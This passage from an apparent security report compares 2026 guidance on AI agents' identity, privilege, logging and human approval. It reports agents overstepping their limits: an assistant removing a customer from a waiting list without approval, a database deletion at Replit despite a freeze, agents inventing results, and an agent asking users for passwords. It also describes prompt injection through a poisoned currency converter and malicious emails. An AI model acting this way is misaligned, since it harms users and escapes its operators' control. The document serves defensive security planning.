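In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published a long list of recommendations for organisations that build or use agents. All six agencies are from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The two American agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance advises against giving an agent the kind of job the procurement agent has, but it also covers nearly every control a company might apply to that agent.

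### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access or a poorly protected identity. Design and configuration risks come from faulty set-up, such as checking permissions only when the system starts. Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in an unwanted way, either because it found a harmful shortcut or because someone tricked it.

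Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes several agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool whose instructions compromise another agent, and that agent spreads false information and gains access to sensitive data.

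The last category is accountability. Several agents might approve a payment together, each handling a small part. If the payment is wrong, the logs may be too scattered for anyone to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

The categories overlap. The poisoned currency converter belongs in at least three because it involves excessive privilege, a prompt injection and a compromised component. The categories are therefore more useful for guiding a security review than for counting incidents.

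Many of the recommended controls are stricter than common practice. The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys, to prove its identity again before each privileged call, and to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code. They also recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and a policy decision point that checks every request. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and any delegation to another agent should have an expiry time and be recorded.

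The agencies recommend recording an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and raising an alert when its stated intentions differ from its behaviour. They also want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's consent. High-impact actions should wait for that consent, and those with the highest stakes should also require several agents to agree.

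Agreement between agents may add little protection. The agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. Two agents that read the same malicious email could also make the same mistake.

The agencies also advise companies to introduce agents in stages, starting with little access and expanding it only after evaluation. If something goes wrong, the company should be able to reduce the agent's autonomy and restore an earlier version.

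### Low-risk tasks only

The guidance's most restrictive recommendation is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the procurement agent, which pays suppliers and reads their bank details. It would also rule out many agents already in use, since most of those Arrakis examined connected to at least one service it classed as sensitive.

The rest of the document fits this sentence poorly. The agencies observe that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure, defence and "mission-critical capabilities". They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which an organisation would hardly need if its agents did only low-risk work. They conclude, more mildly, that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and proceed incrementally until security practices, evaluations and standards mature. Most plausibly, "only" describes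 what organisations should do now, and the other controls are for those that give agents riskier work.

The agencies do not define a low-risk task, and even a task that sounds low-risk, such as booking a gym class, can lead to unapproved changes. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had made such changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse.

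The directorate responded by repeating its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review their actions. However, the user's request was low-risk. The harm came from what the agent could do in the booking system, so a company should judge risk by an agent's access as well as its task. The May guidance also recommends a better test, which is to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it is reversible. By that test, a company might let the procurement agent order headsets up to a fixed sum but not change a supplier's bank details.

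The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all. An ordinary scheduled program could pay the procurement agent's recurring invoices without the risk of prompt injection.

### NIST's concept paper

The February 2026 paper by Booth and colleagues is much narrower, covering only identity and authorization. It comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The paper proposes such a project for agents and invites comments on it, but sets no requirements.

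The project would cover how systems distinguish agents from people, determine what each agent may do, link it to the user it acts for and log its actions. It would also cover tracking where the data and instructions behind an action came from, which is the area most relevant to prompt injection. The finance system could have rejected the payment request if it had a record that the request came from the currency converter's reply.

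The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it might not help a company whose suppliers send their own agents to negotiate. It would also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, which probably rules out assistants like the one EchoLeak attacked.

The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard built on OAuth), SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP. Another, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, resources and policies in a single graph. It can also update permissions in response to events, which might help when an approval goes out of date while a payment waits in a queue.

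Many of the paper's questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task, how an agent can convey the intent of an action, and how a company can keep logs that nobody can tamper with. It also asks how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that combines data from several sources. For example, the procurement agent might be allowed to read each contract, but a table comparing every supplier's prices would be far more valuable to a competitor than any single contract.

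The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, still called the project "planned" there. In mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still had an invitation to comment. The centre had released a summary of the responses but not a draft project description. It had also begun a series of blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but had not yet published a working example for companies to copy.

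In September, NIST (2026) finalized its recommendations for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, a guideline that the concept paper lists as relevant. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that the recommendations cover how federal agencies and cloud providers can issue, verify and revoke tokens securely.

### NIST's other work on agents

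In February, NIST (2026) also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, invited comments on agent security, and planned listening sessions from April. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines "in the coming months". A related NIST (2026) draft, released on 9 November, classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. It is open for comment until 18 December.

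A separate project would adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents, but offers a draft outline only for predictive AI. US federal agencies already use the catalogue, so an agent overlay could change their practice faster than a new framework.

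An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so the project's title does not refer to a more advanced kind of AI.

The same term appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The document covers what to do after an incident more fully than the Five Eyes guidance does, with separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

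A company that adopts these practices would still need a separate plan for hijacked agents. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits, which excludes actions directed by an attacker. The deletion at Replit would probably qualify, but the payment caused by the poisoned currency converter would not.

### OWASP and EU law

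The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its non-binding lists of common software weaknesses, includes identity and privilege abuse as a category in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name this list among their further resources. When they discuss gaps in threat intelligence, however, they refer to an older OWASP list for language models and warn that such frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents.

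European Union law is binding, but only some of it concerns agents directly. Most of the duties that the AI Act (2024) places on users of AI apply to deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that orders headsets would not normally count as high-risk. For a high-risk system, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The deployer must also report serious incidents and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months of logs would only just have reached back to the start of the intrusion at Salesloft.

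These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a company should check which date now applies to its system.

Other EU laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (2016) requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. This data could include the bank details of a self-employed supplier. A company must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The NIS2 Directive (2022) covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in certain sectors. It requires them to have policies on access control and asset management, and to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. None of these laws has specific rules for agents' credentials.

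### How the frameworks compare

The table compares the most detailed guidance, the concept paper and the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems.

| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Booth and colleagues | EU AI Act, high-risk deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keep a trusted registry and compare it with running agents | Considers SCIM for creating, updating and revoking identities | Public authorities must register their use; no general duty for private companies |
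| Distinct identity | Give each agent its own keys or certificates | Asks how to identify agents and distinguish them from people | Not specified |
| Least privilege | Limit access to what the task needs | Asks how to establish it when actions are unpredictable | Not specified; follow the provider's instructions |
| Short-lived credentials | Replace permanent secrets; issue credentials when high-impact actions need them | Asks whether identity data should be temporary | Not specified |
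| Logging | Log tool use, decisions and privilege changes | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof | Keep automatic logs for at least six months |
| Human approval | Require it before high-impact actions | Asks how to link approvals to a person's identity | Assign competent human oversight |
| Incident response | Test procedures to contain and recover from a compromise | Asks how to limit damage after a prompt injection | Report serious incidents |
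| Legal force | None | None; proposes a project | Binding where it applies |

The guidance and the concept paper agree on the general direction, and so do many companies. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to NIST in which Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others called for agents to have distinct identities, limited authority and credentials that a company can revoke at machine speed. Some of these companies, including Okta, sell identity or security products, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

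The frameworks conflict most clearly on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it wherever an error would have serious consequences, and their examples include "network egress", meaning any data leaving the network. The procurement agent sends data out whenever it emails a supplier or searches the web, so read literally, this guidance would require approval for much of its ordinary work. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post based partly on comments on the concept paper, warns that relying too heavily on approvals creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". An agent could also misuse a request for human input to ask for the user's password.

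The two positions are compatible if a company asks for approval only rarely. Yan's experiment supports NIST's concern, because participants who reviewed every action still let many unrequested ones through. NIST points to a possible compromise in which the user approves a "flight plan" for a task instead of each step, much like one approval for the whole headset order.

Frameworks also disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. But a registry and a behavioural baseline work only if the same agent can be identified from month to month. A company can meet both needs by giving the agent a permanent name and short-lived credentials.

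Some of the Five Eyes wording is too vague to audit. "High-impact", "regularly" and "comprehensive" have no thresholds, so one company could require approval for payments above £100 and another only above £100,000, and both could be following the same recommendation. The agencies leave these thresholds to each organisation's assessment of its own risks, which is reasonable for guidance covering everything from defence systems to customer support. However, a vendor's claim to follow the guidance is not very informative unless the vendor also states the limits it chose.

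### Evidence and cost

The Five Eyes guidance relies on hypothetical scenarios and established security principles, and the agencies do not report how much any of their controls reduced harm. They say that weak evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security, and they describe the relevant standards as immature.

Some controls are therefore better justified than others. Least privilege needs little testing to be justified in principle, because an agent cannot use a permission it does not have, but choosing the permissions is difficult, as the errors of Noyan's classifier showed. The case for agent "trust scores", which the agencies recommend lowering after unusual behaviour, is much weaker, because a hijacked agent that makes an ordinary-looking payment would keep its good score.

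Even the US government has no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Individual agencies may still have good registries of their own, but the difficulty of linking them suggests that companies should expect similar trouble with vendors' agents.

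The amount of work involved is a serious objection for small organisations. The Five Eyes guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, about 60 of them in the parts written for vendors and operators. If each of those took two days, which is only a guess, one person would need 120 working days, or about half a year. A ten-person business with one purchasing agent will not spend that much time, and the guidance includes no shorter list for it.

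The objection is strongest for controls that need constant specialist work, such as a policy decision point with detailed rules, several independent monitors or regular attack exercises. It is weaker for the inventory, since a business with two agents can list them on one page. Removing a permission may cost nothing. A small business can also choose products whose vendors provide separate identities and useful logs, although the Drift case shows the danger of relying entirely on a vendor to protect tokens.

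The cheapest control may be not to give an agent access in the first place. A small business that cannot afford to supervise an agent that makes payments can let the agent draft each payment and have an employee release it through the bank. The business loses some of the time it hoped to save, but a malicious email can then produce only a bad draft.

### A possible order of adoption

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list some prerequisites for using agents, but none of these documents ranks all its controls by urgency. The order below is an inference from known incidents and published tests. It is meant for a company that already runs agents.

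1. Require a person to approve the few actions that the company cannot easily undo, such as changing bank details, making large payments and deleting records. The company should enforce this in the finance system or database, because at Replit a freeze that existed only as instructions to the model failed.
2. List every agent, its owner and what each of its credentials can reach. Without this list, the company does not know what to cut or whom to ask.
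3. Switch off agents nobody needs and remove excess permissions. This limits the damage from stolen tokens, malicious text and plain mistakes alike.
4. Give each remaining agent its own identity, then practise shutting it off. A rehearsal may reveal a forgotten refresh token or a vendor's key that the company cannot revoke itself.
5. Store logs where agents cannot alter them, including the text and tool responses that each agent read.
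6. Replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials, starting with those that open the most sensitive systems. This comes later because it may require changes to old software and does little against prompt injection.
7. Add detailed checks on each call, followed by behavioural baselines. These take the most staff time, and the tests of detectors give mixed results.

A small business could reasonably stop after the fifth step if its agents have little access. A company with a permanent key that can export its whole customer database should replace that key immediately, because the theft at Drift showed how much an attacker can do with one credential. A company that cannot require human approval for payments should bring forward one check from the last step by having its finance system compare the account on every payment with an account that the agent has no permission to edit.
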